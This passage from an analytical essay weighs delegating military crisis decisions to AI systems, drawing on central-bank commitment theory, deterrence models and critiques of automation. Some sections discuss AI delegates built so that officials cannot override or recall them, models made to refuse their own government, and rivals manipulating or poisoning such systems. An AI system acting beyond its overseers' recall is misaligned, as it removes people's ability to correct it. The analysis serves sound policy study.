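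The usefulness of a given bias also depends on how much of the decision the delegate controls. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, suppose that policy is a blend of what the banker wants and what the government wants. The effect of the banker's bias then depends on the banker's share of the decision multiplied by the extra weight the banker puts on inflation, so a less independent bank can compensate with a tougher banker. In the example with *s* = 1, a delegate with full control should have a weight of 0.31, but one with half the say should have a weight of about 0.18. An AI system that advises would accordingly need a stronger bias than one that acts. Promoting such an adviser would be dangerous, because if the government gave it full control without retraining it, the state would have a delegate much tougher than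 it wanted. The blend is a poor fit, though, for decisions that have no middle option, such as whether to launch a missile.

### An override that costs something

In Rogoff's model, the best bias depends on the variance of the shocks but not on the shape of their distribution. Suppose 99 crises out of 100 bring no shock and the remaining one brings a shock of 10 in either direction. The variance is still 1 and the best weight is still 0.31. But in that one crisis, the state loses about 41 with the best hawk and about 60 with the doomsday machine. A government might reasonably want to keep its hawk for ordinary crises and take back control in that one.

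The economist Susanne Lohmann added this possibility in 1992. In her version the government can overrule the central banker, but only at a cost. Debelle and Fischer explain that the government never does so in equilibrium, because the banker knows when it would step in and gives way just enough to prevent it. The banker responds more than proportionately to large shocks and keeps to the tough policy when shocks are small.

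The numbers in the emergency example show how much room there is for such an arrangement. With a banker at 0.31 and no shock, the government would gain only about 0.12 by setting inflation itself. After the bad shock it would gain about 9. If overruling the banker costs 1, it is plainly not worth doing in ordinary times and plainly worth doing in the emergency. The banker, left alone, would respond to the bad shock with inflation of about 2.7. To avoid being overruled, the banker goes to about 4.7, a good deal closer to the 5.7 that the government would choose. (These figures keep expected inflation at 0.31, which so rare an event barely changes.)

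If the override cost less than 0.12, the government would use it even when nothing had happened. The public would know this, so the tough banker would have no effect on expectations. If the override cost far more than 9, the banker could ignore it. Real policymakers also seem to weigh the cost of abandoning a commitment. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) note that stronger exchange rate commitments cost governments more to abandon, and they regard this as a key reason why policymakers hold back from making them.

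Law and politics would have to deter a government from overriding an AI delegate. A statute might let the head of government cancel the system's decision only with the recorded agreement of others, such as the defence minister and the leaders of the legislature. It might also require the government to publish the decision at once and retire the system for five years. An override would then damage the reputations of the officials involved and leave the state without its delegate in the next crisis. They would accept those consequences to stop a war that had started by accident, but not over a minor incident.

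Some ways of discouraging an override would defeat its purpose. A compulsory six-hour wait deters casual interference, but it does the most harm in a fast emergency, when the government most needs the override. Technical obstacles such as scattered keys or disabled communications have the same problem. A fine that the government pays into its own treasury costs it nothing, so it is no deterrent. The penalty should be heavy for the people who decide, known beforehand, and should not work by delaying action.

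Lohmann's banker also foresees the override and gives way first, which an AI system might not do. If developers build a system that ignores the government's likely reaction, officials will have to use the override whenever a shock is large enough, and incur the penalty each time. If developers train the system to give way before an override, it will have to predict what officials are about to do. A rival could then try to mislead it, for instance by spreading reports that the cabinet was about to back down. Developers could avoid the prediction problem by writing in an exception for, say, strong evidence of a false alarm, but this would again require them to describe the emergency in advance.

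### Changing the incentives and not the character

The trait that lets Rogoff's banker keep average inflation low also weakens the banker's response to shocks. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed that a suitable contract can keep average inflation low without weakening that response. The banker can have the same preferences as society, as long as the banker's rewards depend on actual inflation.

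In the simplified model, the contract charges the banker *Lk* for every unit of inflation. The charge exactly cancels the temptation to inflate, so average inflation is zero. Because the charge is the same for every unit, the banker still cushions shocks as society would. With *L* and *k* at 1, society's loss is 0.75 when *s* is 1 and 1.50 when *s* is 4, compared with 0.87 and 1.73 under the best conservative bankers. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, reached the same result by giving the banker an inflation target below the rate society wants. In the example, the target would be −1.

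The same idea could apply to an AI system, even though it has no salary to adjust. Developers might make the system as averse to war as the government is and add a fixed penalty for each unit it concedes. With no news, it would hold firm. After bad news, it would concede 0.5 for each unit of bad news, as the government would, compared with 0.24 for the hawk. A government can change a human official's incentives by rewriting a contract, but it can't change the official's temperament that way. With an AI system, developers would make either change by choosing the training objective. If they could set that objective accurately, they would have little reason in this model to make the delegate less averse to war, because adding the penalty would work better.

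That condition may not hold, and some case for a hawk remains. Herrendorf and Lockwood's *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* considers a temptation to inflate that varies because wage setters learn something about the coming shock before they sign their contracts. When the government cannot adjust the central banker's contract to every such circumstance, a conservative banker can still be worth having, even alongside contracts and targets. The temptation to back down in a crisis seems to vary too. It would differ between an uninhabited reef and a capital city, so a single fixed penalty would be too small for some crises and too large for others.

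Someone also has to enforce a contract, and the economist Bennett McCallum objected that a government with a reason to inflate has the same reason not to enforce one, so delegation only moves the problem. In *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, Walsh (1995) named New Zealand's system as the closest to a performance contract, with clear procedures for setting targets and holding the bank to account, but wrote that it had not really faced a test. Debelle and Fischer describe New Zealand's bank as free to choose its methods but not its goals. A government could divide the work with an AI delegate in the same way, by defining which outcomes it would accept and letting the system choose the moves.

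### How well the theory did for central banks

If the model described central banks well, countries with tough bankers should have had steadier prices and less steady output. Debelle and Fischer found that industrialised countries with steadier inflation from 1960 to 1992 tended to have steadier growth as well, although the relationship was not statistically significant without Greece. Other researchers had found that independent central banks brought lower inflation with no loss of growth. Debelle and Fischer doubted that these results showed toughness does no economic harm, because they thought countries with independent banks probably also had more disciplined governments, smaller shocks of their own making and more able officials.

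Their comparison of Germany with the United States supports the doubt. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, was famous for its toughness, so people should have expected low inflation and accepted it without a deep recession. Yet Germany lost about 3.6 per cent of a year's output for each percentage point by which it reduced inflation in 1981–86, while the United States lost about 1.8 per cent per point in 1980–84. Across countries, more output was lost in recessions where the central bank was more independent. Debelle and Fischer concluded that workers and employers don't take such banks' reputation into account, and that the banks have to keep proving their toughness through their actions. Financial markets did seem to believe the Bundesbank, so a reputation may influence one audience and not another.

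Eijffinger and Hoeberichts used data on nineteen industrialised countries to test more directly whether four factors affect the best degree of toughness as theory predicts. Only the benefit from surprise inflation was statistically significant. The size of shocks, which matters most for the argument against extreme bias, was not. They suspected that restrictions in their statistical model were the cause. The claim that larger shocks call for a milder delegate therefore rests on the theoretical model and has little support from the record of central banks.

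### Where a crisis differs from monetary policy

A central bank sets policy every few weeks and faces the same public each time, so it can build a reputation. In Barro and Gordon's model, a government that breaks its word faces one period in which the public expects high inflation. With the simple costs used earlier, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is (1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*), where *q* is the value it puts today on one unit of benefit next period. If *q* is 0.95, it can promise 0.03 and has little need for a special banker. If the next occasion is so distant that *q* is 0.5, it can promise only 0.33. If there is no next occasion, the lowest credible figure is 1, the same as with no reputation. Serious crises between a given pair of states are rare, and the leader in office may never see a second one. Delegation could therefore be worth more to a state than to a central bank. But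 a state also has far fewer chances to show that its delegate is tough. If the Bundesbank had to prove itself in one recession after another, a nuclear delegate would struggle to establish the same credibility.

Because crises are rare, there is also little data on them. A central bank can estimate the size of economic shocks from decades of statistics, while a state would have to guess how much unforeseen events will matter in its next confrontation. A moderate bias makes this guess less risky. In the table of bankers, a government that picks the best delegate for *s* = 1 when *s* is really 4, or the reverse, adds less than 0.1 to its loss, while one that picks *M* = 0 when *s* is 4 adds almost 0.8.

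The public can see inflation and interest rates, and central banks publish their decisions. States do not publish the offers they make to rivals in private, and a rival may see little of the delegate before the crisis. The model assumes that the public knows *M*, but a hawkish delegate deters a rival only if the rival can see that it is hawkish.

Most mistakes in monetary policy are reversible, but a missile strike is not. A central bank that raises interest rates too far can cut them at its next meeting, though some people will have lost their jobs for a while. The squared terms in the loss also make harm grow smoothly with the size of an error, whereas a small misstep in a crisis can start a war. Because the model includes only degrees of danger and not war itself, the figures of 0.31 and 0.53 are not settings for a real system, nor do they give the chance of war at which delegation stops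 being worthwhile. Allowing for catastrophe would presumably make the best delegate milder, or the override easier to use.

Another difference from central banking is that a rival in a crisis is an adversary. Millions of workers and firms try to forecast inflation accurately, and none of them gains by making the central bank fail. In Barro and Gordon's version, the policymaker even shares the public's preferences. A rival wants the state to concede, and it can create some of the shocks itself, for example by staging a mobilisation or a near-collision at sea so that the state's delegate sees danger and gives way. Each unit of danger that the rival fakes would win it a concession of 0.5 from the government, 0.24 from the hawk and nothing from the doomsday machine. This is also a drawback of the delegate with a penalty for conceding, which responds to news as readily as the government does.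 The larger the share of news in a crisis that comes from the rival rather than from accidents and misunderstandings, the tougher the delegate should be. A delegate that could reliably tell a staged scare from a real one would avoid this trade-off, but so would a government that could do the same.

In the model, lower expected inflation always benefits society, so a tougher banker can do harm only by responding badly to shocks. In a crisis, however, a rival that expects no concessions has options besides backing down, including attacking before the delegate can.

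## The case for a dovish agent

If fear is a rival's main reason for attacking, a state may do better with a delegate milder than itself. Economists studying how the owners of competing firms should pay their managers found a similar choice between tough and mild agents.

### When toughness makes a rival tougher

In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) consider two firms whose owners care only about profit. Each owner writes a contract that pays the manager for a mix of profit and sales. The managers learn each other's contracts and then compete. Rewarding sales makes a manager aggressive, because the manager counts only part of production costs, while penalizing sales makes a manager soft.

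If the firms choose how much to produce, an aggressive manager produces more. This lowers the market price, and the rival's best reply is to produce less. If the firms instead set prices for similar but not identical products, a soft manager charges more, and the rival's best reply is to charge more too. Owners therefore want aggressive managers when firms choose quantities and soft ones when firms set prices. The table gives each firm's profit in an example where both earn 400 if their managers maximise profit.

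| Owners' choice | Firms set quantities (aggressive managers) | Firms set prices (soft managers) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither changes the manager's incentives | 400 each | 400 each |
| One does | 450, and 225 for the rival | 415, and 479 for the rival |
| Both do | 288 each | 506 each |

(In the quantity market, the price is 100 minus total output, and a unit costs 40. In the price market, a firm sells 25 minus its own price plus 0.8 times its rival's, and a unit costs 5.)

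The soft manager earns the owner a little more, but the rival gains much more. A government might find it hard to accept an adversary gaining more, even if it gained too. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found the same contrast, with price competition moving towards collusion and quantity competition away from it.

Economists call the firms' quantities strategic substitutes because toughness by one firm makes the other yield. Prices are strategic complements because each firm's best reply is to move its price in the same direction as the other's, so toughness by one makes the other tougher. Baliga (2023) applies the distinction to war in his lecture slides, *Mutual Fear and Conflict*. A threat deters when actions are strategic substitutes and escalates the conflict when they are complements. He quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye, who described the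 First World War as an unwanted spiral of hostility and the Second as a failure to deter Hitler.

Fershtman and Judd note that if one firm sets a price while the other fixes a quantity, their owners may want to push their managers in opposite directions. Similarly, one state in a crisis might need a hawkish agent while its rival would do better with a dovish one.

### A crisis driven by fear

Suppose two armed states each have to decide whether to attack, without knowing what the other will do.

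| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 each | −20 for the state, 8 for the rival |
| State attacks | 8 for the state, −20 for the rival | −5 each |

Both sides prefer peace, worth 10, to a successful surprise attack, worth 8. But a state that puts the chance of being attacked at *q* expects 10 − 30*q* from holding back and 8 − 13*q* from attacking, so it holds back only if *q* is below 2/17, or about 12 per cent.

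Even a small risk can then spread. Suppose each side thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other's leader is an aggressor who will attack regardless, a 10 per cent chance that the leader is nervous, and an 80 per cent chance that the leader has the payoffs in the table. A nervous leader would get 9 from a surprise attack, and so attacks if the risk is above about 6 per cent. The 10 per cent risk from aggressors is enough to make nervous leaders attack, which raises the total risk to 20 per cent, so ordinary leaders attack too. Everybody attacks, although nine leaders in ten would have preferred peace. Baliga models this kind of contagion, formalising what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

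Suppose one state hands the decision to a delegate that never strikes first, and the rival can see this. A nervous or ordinary rival holds back, because it no longer fears an attack and would get only 9 or 8 from attacking, instead of 10. Only an aggressor still attacks. The state's expected payoff is 7, compared with −5 if both sides had attacked. With these payoffs, the delegate is worth having as long as the chance of facing an aggressor is below 50 per cent. It adds nothing if the two sides would have kept the peace anyway.

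A government could not get this result just by promising not to attack. A state planning a surprise attack would make the same promise, because it would get 8 if its rival held back and −5 if the rival didn't. Baliga shows that when actions are strategic complements, a pacifist who knows the leader's intentions can't usefully vouch for the leader either, because the pacifist would also vouch for an aggressive one. If the government uses a delegate that will not strike first, the rival has to verify the delegate but doesn't have to take anyone's word.

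The argument depends on the rival preferring peace to a successful attack. If a surprise attack were worth 12 to the rival instead of 8, the rival would attack the mild delegate every time and the state would get −20. The territory example has the same problem, since a delegate that conceded would let the rival gain 40 by challenging. A state that chooses a dove therefore has to be fairly confident that its rival is afraid and not greedy. Frightened and greedy rivals can look alike from outside, because both build weapons and say that the other side started it.

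Officials may also misread the situation because they never consider the peaceful outcome. Baliga quotes a British army memorandum of 1903, discussed by the political scientist Robert Jervis, about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a line, and favoured building one, but did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

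Baliga also derives conditions under which each logic applies. In his model, two sides share a territory equally and either can claim more. Toughness deters if fighting is very costly, but it provokes if fighting is less costly, moving first gives a large enough advantage, and losing territory hurts more than gaining it helps. This suggests that a dove suits a crisis in which a surprise attack would probably succeed and war would be bearable. A simple reading favors a hawk in nuclear crises, because war would be so costly, but the model in its basic form gives both sides the same cost of fighting. It therefore leaves out a first strike that disarms the victim and spares the attacker, which is the possibility that would make a nuclear rival most afraid of waiting.

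### Reassuring a rival that is losing ground

A rival may also fear what a state will do once it has grown stronger. In his 1995 article, Fearon explained how this can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will make it keep the promise. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

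Suppose the two states are dividing something that yields 1 this year and 1 next year. A war costs each side 0.2, and the winner takes all the remaining yield. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year, so war is worth 1.2 to it. Next year, its chance will be only 10 per cent. War will then be worth less than nothing to it, so the rising state will be able to demand all of that year's yield. Even if the rising state gives up all of this year's yield, peace is worth only 1 to the declining state, which therefore attacks.

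Both states would prefer a deal that gives the declining state 0.65 each year to a war. Over the two years, the declining state would get 1.3 instead of the 1.2 it expects from war, and the rising state would get 0.7 instead of 0.4. But next year the rising state could take 1 instead of the 0.35 it had agreed to. A delegate could solve this problem if it controlled the rising state's bargaining next year and would never demand more than 0.35. The rising state would hand its future power to an agent less willing to use it, and would gain 0.3 overall by avoiding the war.

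Once the reassurance has worked, the declining state has let its best chance to fight go by, and the rising state could gain 0.65 by removing the dovish delegate. The declining state may by then be too weak to object. With a hawkish delegate, the incentive to cancel arises after the threat has failed, and both sides share it.

### Could the United States promise restraint with advanced AI?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this problem to a future in which the United States gets very powerful AI well before its adversaries. Those adversaries might fear that the United States would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way in every area indefinitely, and might start a war to prevent it. Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may not be technically possible, but adversaries might still act on their fear of it.

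They conclude that a credible promise of restraint is very hard to make if an adversary is certain that the United States will get this advantage and would use it to threaten other countries' survival. Such a promise might be achievable with a great deal of policy effort and technical breakthroughs. Restraint is more feasible if the adversary has more realistic doubts about American capabilities and intentions. They argue that restraint is worth weighing against other strategies, but do not claim that it is the best one.

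Spending money to show good intentions does little here. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so it would pay the same amount and wait. In the two-year example, a payment of 0.3 this year leaves next year's temptation at 0.65. A penalty for breaking its promise could work, but it would have to be at least as large as the temptation. Patell and Guest suggest housing American AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction that could seize or destroy them. But advanced AI might make a country so rich that any penalty it could agree to now would later seem trivial.

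Their proposals also include two measures similar to a dovish delegate. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, although power might change them or successors might replace them. Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave. Patell and Guest think this would send a signal even if Americans could get around it fairly easily. To provide a guarantee, the model would have to refuse its own government's requests, and so would any other advanced model the government had. It would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with access to the weights can often undo such training cheaply.

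The example also illustrates the more hopeful conclusion. Suppose the declining state thinks there is only an even chance that power will shift. If power doesn't shift, the state can count on at least 0.5 next year, because war would still be worth that much to it. Waiting is then worth up to 1.25 if the rising state is generous this year, compared with 1.2 from war. Modest doubt about the shift can therefore prevent war without any delegate, and in a less favourable case an only partly believable delegate might be enough. Patell and Guest add that restraint may have to last only until the adversary catches up.

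### Hawks who make peace, and sympathetic ambassadors

Governments do not seem eager to appoint doves. In Matt Malis's model of crisis appointments, leaders never pick dovish advisers. Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, argues that peace made by hawks lasts longer, using a model in which two distrustful states try to learn over two periods whether they can cooperate.

The usual explanation is that voters know less than their leaders about foreign affairs. When a dove proposes a deal with an enemy, they can't tell whether it is a good deal or one the leader would have wanted anyway. They have better reason to trust a deal proposed by a hawk. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, accepts this for leaders who face elections but argues that doves do better where leaders do not. Ronald Reagan and the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin needed hawkish reputations to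 win support at home. Mikhail Gorbachev and the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat were freer to act on their dovish preferences, which made them attractive partners for the other side. Both of Goldfien's cases ended in better relations, so they are weak evidence of how often other pairings fail.

Foreign audiences may also prefer doves. Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, ran two survey experiments in which Americans responded to peace overtures from foreign leaders. Americans were more likely to support cooperation when the foreign leader was a dove than when the leader was a hawk. The respondents were members of the public, though, and a foreign ministry may judge differently.

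Which of these arguments applies depends on the AI system's role. If the system advises the government, a hawkish system's recommendation to compromise would provide political cover at home, while voters could dismiss the same recommendation from a known dove. If the system controls the decision to attack, the rival's fear matters more. But the government that installs it still has to win elections, and an opposition party could easily campaign against a machine designed to be soft on the enemy and promise to switch it off.

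The political scientist David Lindsey's work on ambassadors runs against the case for hawkish appointments. In his 2017 article *Diplomacy Through Agents* and then in *Delegated Diplomacy*, he argued that a diplomat can be credible to a host country when the government at home cannot. The diplomat needs some sympathy for the host, but not so much as to take its side entirely.

In the fear example, suppose a government plans to attack and wants its ambassador to say that it will not. If the rival believes the lie and holds back, the government gains 13 (8 instead of −5) and the rival loses 15 (−20 instead of −5). An ambassador who cares only about the home country will lie, but one who gives the rival's payoff at least 87 per cent of the weight given to the home country's will refuse. The rival can therefore believe this ambassador's promise of peace, provided it knows the ambassador's sympathies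 and knows that the ambassador is aware of the government's plans. Baliga's pacifist lacks this concern for the other side, so the rival cannot rely on the pacifist's assurances.

Lindsey tested his theory with more than 1,300 diplomatic biographies from declassified intelligence records, and with case studies of American ambassadors to Britain and Germany around the First World War. A former diplomat who reviewed the book for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, compared the sympathetic diplomat's role to mediation. A government could in principle design an AI envoy to have the right amount of sympathy. But it would have to give the envoy accurate information about its plans, and it might hesitate to share them with a system it had made unwilling to lie to the enemy.

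### Mild on first use, firm in reply

A state that cannot tell whether its rival is fearful or greedy could choose a delegate that never strikes first but reliably retaliates if attacked. A fearful rival has no reason to strike such a delegate. The greedy rival gets 12 from a surprise attack and 10 from peace. If retaliation would reduce its payoff by 10, it holds back when it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 20 per cent. This kind of delegate also works in the territory example, provided it fights only when challenged.

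This delegate is dovish about starting a war but may be hawkish about continuing one. If the state would not want to retaliate after a devastating attack, its threat to do so has the same credibility problem as any other threat. Retaliation also depends on the state's weapons surviving. If a surprise attack can destroy most of them, the chance of a reply may drop below 20 per cent, and the promise not to strike first leaves the state exposed.

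Patell and Guest discuss a technical version called active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler. These are weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict offensive use, for example by allowing them to fire only after an enemy attack. A rival would have to believe that the limits were real and that they covered enough of the arsenal. The weapons would also have to recognise an attack correctly, even though the owner might fake one to unlock them or an enemy might hide one to keep them locked. A geographical limit, which disables a missile if it crosses a certain line, would be simpler because the missile would only have to detect its own location. But it would also rule out retaliation beyond that line.

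A state could also divide mildness and firmness between two agents. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* argues that a dove has more bargaining leverage when the domestic opposition is hawkish. The other side concedes more to keep the dove in office and avoid a tougher successor. A government could imitate this by letting a mild AI system negotiate and passing a law that hands the talks to a tougher system if they fail. That might win concessions from a rival that believed the law would be followed. But if the tougher system also controlled weapons, a frightened rival would have a reason to attack just before the handover.

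## The case for keeping crisis decisions with people

Delegating to a hawk, a moderately tough delegate or a dove takes the decision away from the people who would otherwise make it during the crisis. Some critics object to this whatever the delegate's disposition, because they think the wars that delegation could cause outweigh the added credibility.

### How much risk the gain is worth

In the territory example, if the rival is certain to challenge a defender without a delegate, delegation leaves the defender better off only if the chance of war is below 40 per cent. That limit is the 40 the defender loses by conceding divided by the 100 it loses in a war. It applies to the total chance of war, *w*, including wars the delegate starts over a false alarm and wars with rivals whom the threat fails to deter.

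The limit is this high only because the loss from war in the example is two and a half times the loss from conceding. If the loss from war is 10,000, the limit drops to 0.4 per cent. The limit also depends on what would have happened without the delegate. If the rival would have challenged only one time in four, the defender could expect to lose 10 instead of 40, and both limits fall to a quarter. If instead a human leader could have settled the challenge with a quiet compromise, losing 20, both limits fall by half.

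| Without a delegate | Expected loss | Limit if war costs 100 | Limit if war costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival certain to challenge, defender concedes | 40 | 40% | 0.4% |
| Rival certain to challenge, leaders find a compromise | 20 | 20% | 0.2% |
| Rival challenges one time in four, defender concedes | 10 | 10% | 0.1% |

People also start wars by mistake, so a fair comparison counts only the risk the delegate adds. If human leaders would have started the 10,000-point war by mistake 1 per cent of the time, the limit in the first row rises from 0.4 to about 1.4 per cent. A delegate that made fewer mistakes than people would be worth having even if it deterred nobody. Critics therefore need to show that a machine would make things worse.

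These limits are for a single crisis, but a system that is always switched on can make a mistake on any day. If the state faces one such challenge every ten years, the chance of accidental war must be no higher than 0.04 per cent a year. With one serious false warning a year, the system could mishandle no more than one warning in 2,500. To be 95 per cent confident of this from tests alone, developers would need about 7,500 realistic and independent trials without a failure.

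### False warnings

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided that the signal was an error and reported a false alarm, as Field (2019) recounts in *Strangelove redux*. Depp and Scharre (2024) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that he was suspicious because the number of missiles was oddly low and the early-warning radars had not picked them up.

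Designers could program a machine to wait for confirmation from a second kind of sensor. American practice already requires two independent kinds, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm an attack. It would be harder to program a machine to discount a warning because it showed only five missiles. That judgment depends on understanding what an attack is for, since a country trying to disarm the Soviet Union would hardly have started with so few.

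Confirmation by a second sensor also helps less than it seems to when real attacks are very rare. Suppose there is one false warning a year and one real attack every thousand years. A machine that responded to every warning would start a thousand accidental wars for each real attack it answered. If it waited for a second sensor that wrongly confirmed one false warning in a hundred, it would still start ten accidental wars for each real attack, so a person has to judge whether an attack makes sense.

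A hawkish disposition makes the delegate's threat believable, but it also makes such errors more likely because the delegate will act on weaker evidence. Suppose a delegate rates fighting a real challenge 20 points above conceding, and an unnecessary war as a loss of 100 points. It will fight if it estimates more than an 83 per cent chance that the challenge is real. If it rates fighting 60 points above conceding, that threshold falls to 63 per cent.

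Petrov reported to superiors who would still have had to decide what to do, so his case does not prove that a machine in his place would have started a war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says the episode illustrates the risk and adds that developers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks because data on nuclear war is lacking. Armed forces that trusted the system might cut watch officers, leaving nobody to do what Petrov did. But Horowitz also notes that militaries test their equipment because they want it to work, and that tired or angry people make mistakes an algorithm might avoid. He finds too little evidence to settle the matter.

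### Speed, and situations nobody planned for

The 2010 stock market flash crash is the usual example of the danger of machine speed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) reports critics' explanation of such crashes, in which trading algorithms get locked into selling in response to each other's sales, so fast that people do not realise what is happening until it is over. Leys fears that the autonomous weapons of two hostile states could interact in the same way, and that neither state could be sure when its own might fire first.

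A stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone, but no authority can halt two states' weapons at once. The comparison with trading has limits, though, because a crisis delegate does not have to be fast while it bargains. Speed matters more for a system like the Phalanx, a gun on American warships that crews can set to fire at incoming missiles automatically, because they could lose the ship while waiting for approval. But the Phalanx only has to recognise a missile, while a crisis delegate has to decide what an attack means and how to answer it, which is much harder to do well in seconds.

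More experience with these systems may not make them safer. Leys argues that armed forces will keep replacing them with newer ones, so the lessons of one encounter may not apply to the next. He also argues that a perfectly predictable weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy. This is a problem for using such a weapon as a commitment device, because it deters only if a rival can predict what it will do.

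One of Leys's five crisis scenarios shows an event that designers might not foresee. An American fighter with four autonomous escort aircraft flies through an air defence zone that China has declared over disputed islands. A Chinese drone comes too close to the fighter for an escort to shoot at it safely, so the escort rams it. Leys thinks both governments would be less likely to escalate than if a pilot had died. He contrasts the American outcry when Iran detained ten sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a Navy submersible drone that December. But leaders might send drones where they would not have sent pilots, so crises over disputed territory could become more frequent, though each would be less dangerous.

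In that scenario, people still decide how to respond to the collision. An AI delegate instructed to respond to any loss with force might treat the wrecked drone like the death of a pilot, unless its developers had thought to distinguish the two.

### Tampering by third parties

An enemy or a third party can also probe a delegate for weaknesses. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, distinguishes two kinds of failure in nuclear command. Forces may fail to act on a proper order, perhaps because someone has attacked the network or corrupted the training data, or they may act without a proper order, perhaps because someone has faked an attack. An Arms Control Association review of his book *AI and the Bomb* describes his idea of "catalytic nuclear war", in which a terrorist group or a state without nuclear weapons uses AI to start a war between states that have them.

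Commitment makes this sort of sabotage easier. It works only if the rival knows what will provoke the delegate, and others may then find out what to fake. If a saboteur has even a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in a crisis, that risk alone exceeds the 0.4 per cent limit. A person can at least ask who would gain from a war, although there may be little time to find out. In September 2026, American and Chinese experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

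Disconnecting a weapon from outside communications would protect it against some hacking but, as Leys points out, would also make it harder to command. This might be an advantage in a commitment device, because the government could not call the weapon off if it lost its nerve. But it also could not call the weapon off if it had a good reason to.

### Getting out of a crisis

In Leys's last scenario, the United States and China fight in the South China Sea and destroy much of each other's satellite communications. Before losing contact, the United States sends out a few such weapons, stealthy submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese naval ship they encounter. Two weeks later, the United Nations arranges a ceasefire. A submersible that has not received word of it sinks a Chinese cruiser, American officials admit that they cannot recall the others, and China breaks off the talks.

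The submersibles make the American threat fully credible but prevent the United States from promising that the attacks will stop. China has less reason to accept terms if the attacks will continue anyway. Letting officials override the system at a penalty, as Lohmann proposed for central banks, would not help here because they have no way to send the order.

People can also end a crisis by accepting a convenient story. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air defence battery shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying several prominent politicians, and Russia claims, in a way nobody can check, that the automatic targeting may have malfunctioned. The United States, which as Turkey's ally faces demands to strike Russian forces, could treat the shooting as an accident and call for inspections instead. Autonomy helps calm this crisis only because the people deciding how to respond can overlook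 their doubts. Leys adds that they might still decide to retaliate to protect their credibility.

Johnson expects automation to make such diplomacy harder. A state often needs to signal both that it will fight if pressed and that it is holding back for now. At machine speed, there may be no time to send or consider a message this subtle. He concludes that the danger of brinkmanship with AI outweighs any likely bargaining benefit. On the other side, he says that leaders may lose less face by stepping back from a risk that neither of them controls.

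Johnson acknowledges that his arguments, like Schelling's, are mostly deductive because there is so little evidence on nuclear escalation. But he cites two common biases that would affect the break-even calculation. Leaders tend to overestimate their control over events, so they would probably underestimate *w*. They also tend to see adversaries as more centralised and disciplined than they are, so they may mistake a rival's accident for a deliberate attack.

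### How people can make a threat credible

The case for a delegate assumes that people would not carry out the threat. But when war would be very destructive, even a small chance that they would is enough to deter a rival. Suppose the rival would also lose 10,000 in a war. If the rival puts the chance of a fight at *p*, a challenge is worth 40(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p*, which is negative once *p* is above about 0.4 per cent. A government would have to be extraordinarily predictable for its rival to be about 99.6 per cent sure of a concession.

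A rival has good reason to allow for the chance that leaders would retaliate even when doing so no longer protects anything. Johnson cites research on revenge to explain why leaders readily commit to such retaliation. After a nuclear attack, anger could lead them to retaliate, which is what an automatic system is meant to ensure. Schelling's threat that "leaves something to chance" deters in a similar way, because the rival cannot be sure that even a cautious government will keep control of events.

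Still, nuclear weapons do not prevent every challenge. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan during a several-day conflict in May 2025. A rival may expect a limited attack to bring only a limited response, and in such cases an AI delegate could still strengthen deterrence.

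Putting soldiers in danger can also commit a state to fight. Schelling observed that a small American force on an ally's soil could not stop an invasion, but its soldiers' deaths could guarantee a wider war. Leys imagines Congress replacing the American troops on the border between North and South Korea with robots. The robots might fight just as well, but an American president would face less pressure to avenge them. South Korea might then trust the alliance less and build its own nuclear weapons.

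To restore the commitment, the United States could program the robots to strike North Korea if enough North Korean troops crossed the border, and to cut off contact with their own commanders at that moment. Leys calls this a doomsday device and warns that a glitch or a large military exercise could trigger it. In this scenario, delegation mainly solves a problem that arose because robots replaced the soldiers.

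### Shorter warning times

The main argument for automation is that people may soon have too little time to decide. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, note that Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, while land-based missiles take about 30 minutes and submarine-launched ones about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles could destroy parts of the command system first. An enemy might then hope to strike before the president could order a response. They propose a system in which the president chooses responses in advance, and AI detects an attack, selects the response that fits it and directs the forces.

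Unlike a hawkish delegate, this system would follow the president's own earlier wishes and act only after detecting an attack. It also addresses doubts about the United States' ability to retaliate rather than its willingness. Even if the argument is right, it supports automating the reply to a nuclear attack, but not the handling of a territorial dispute.

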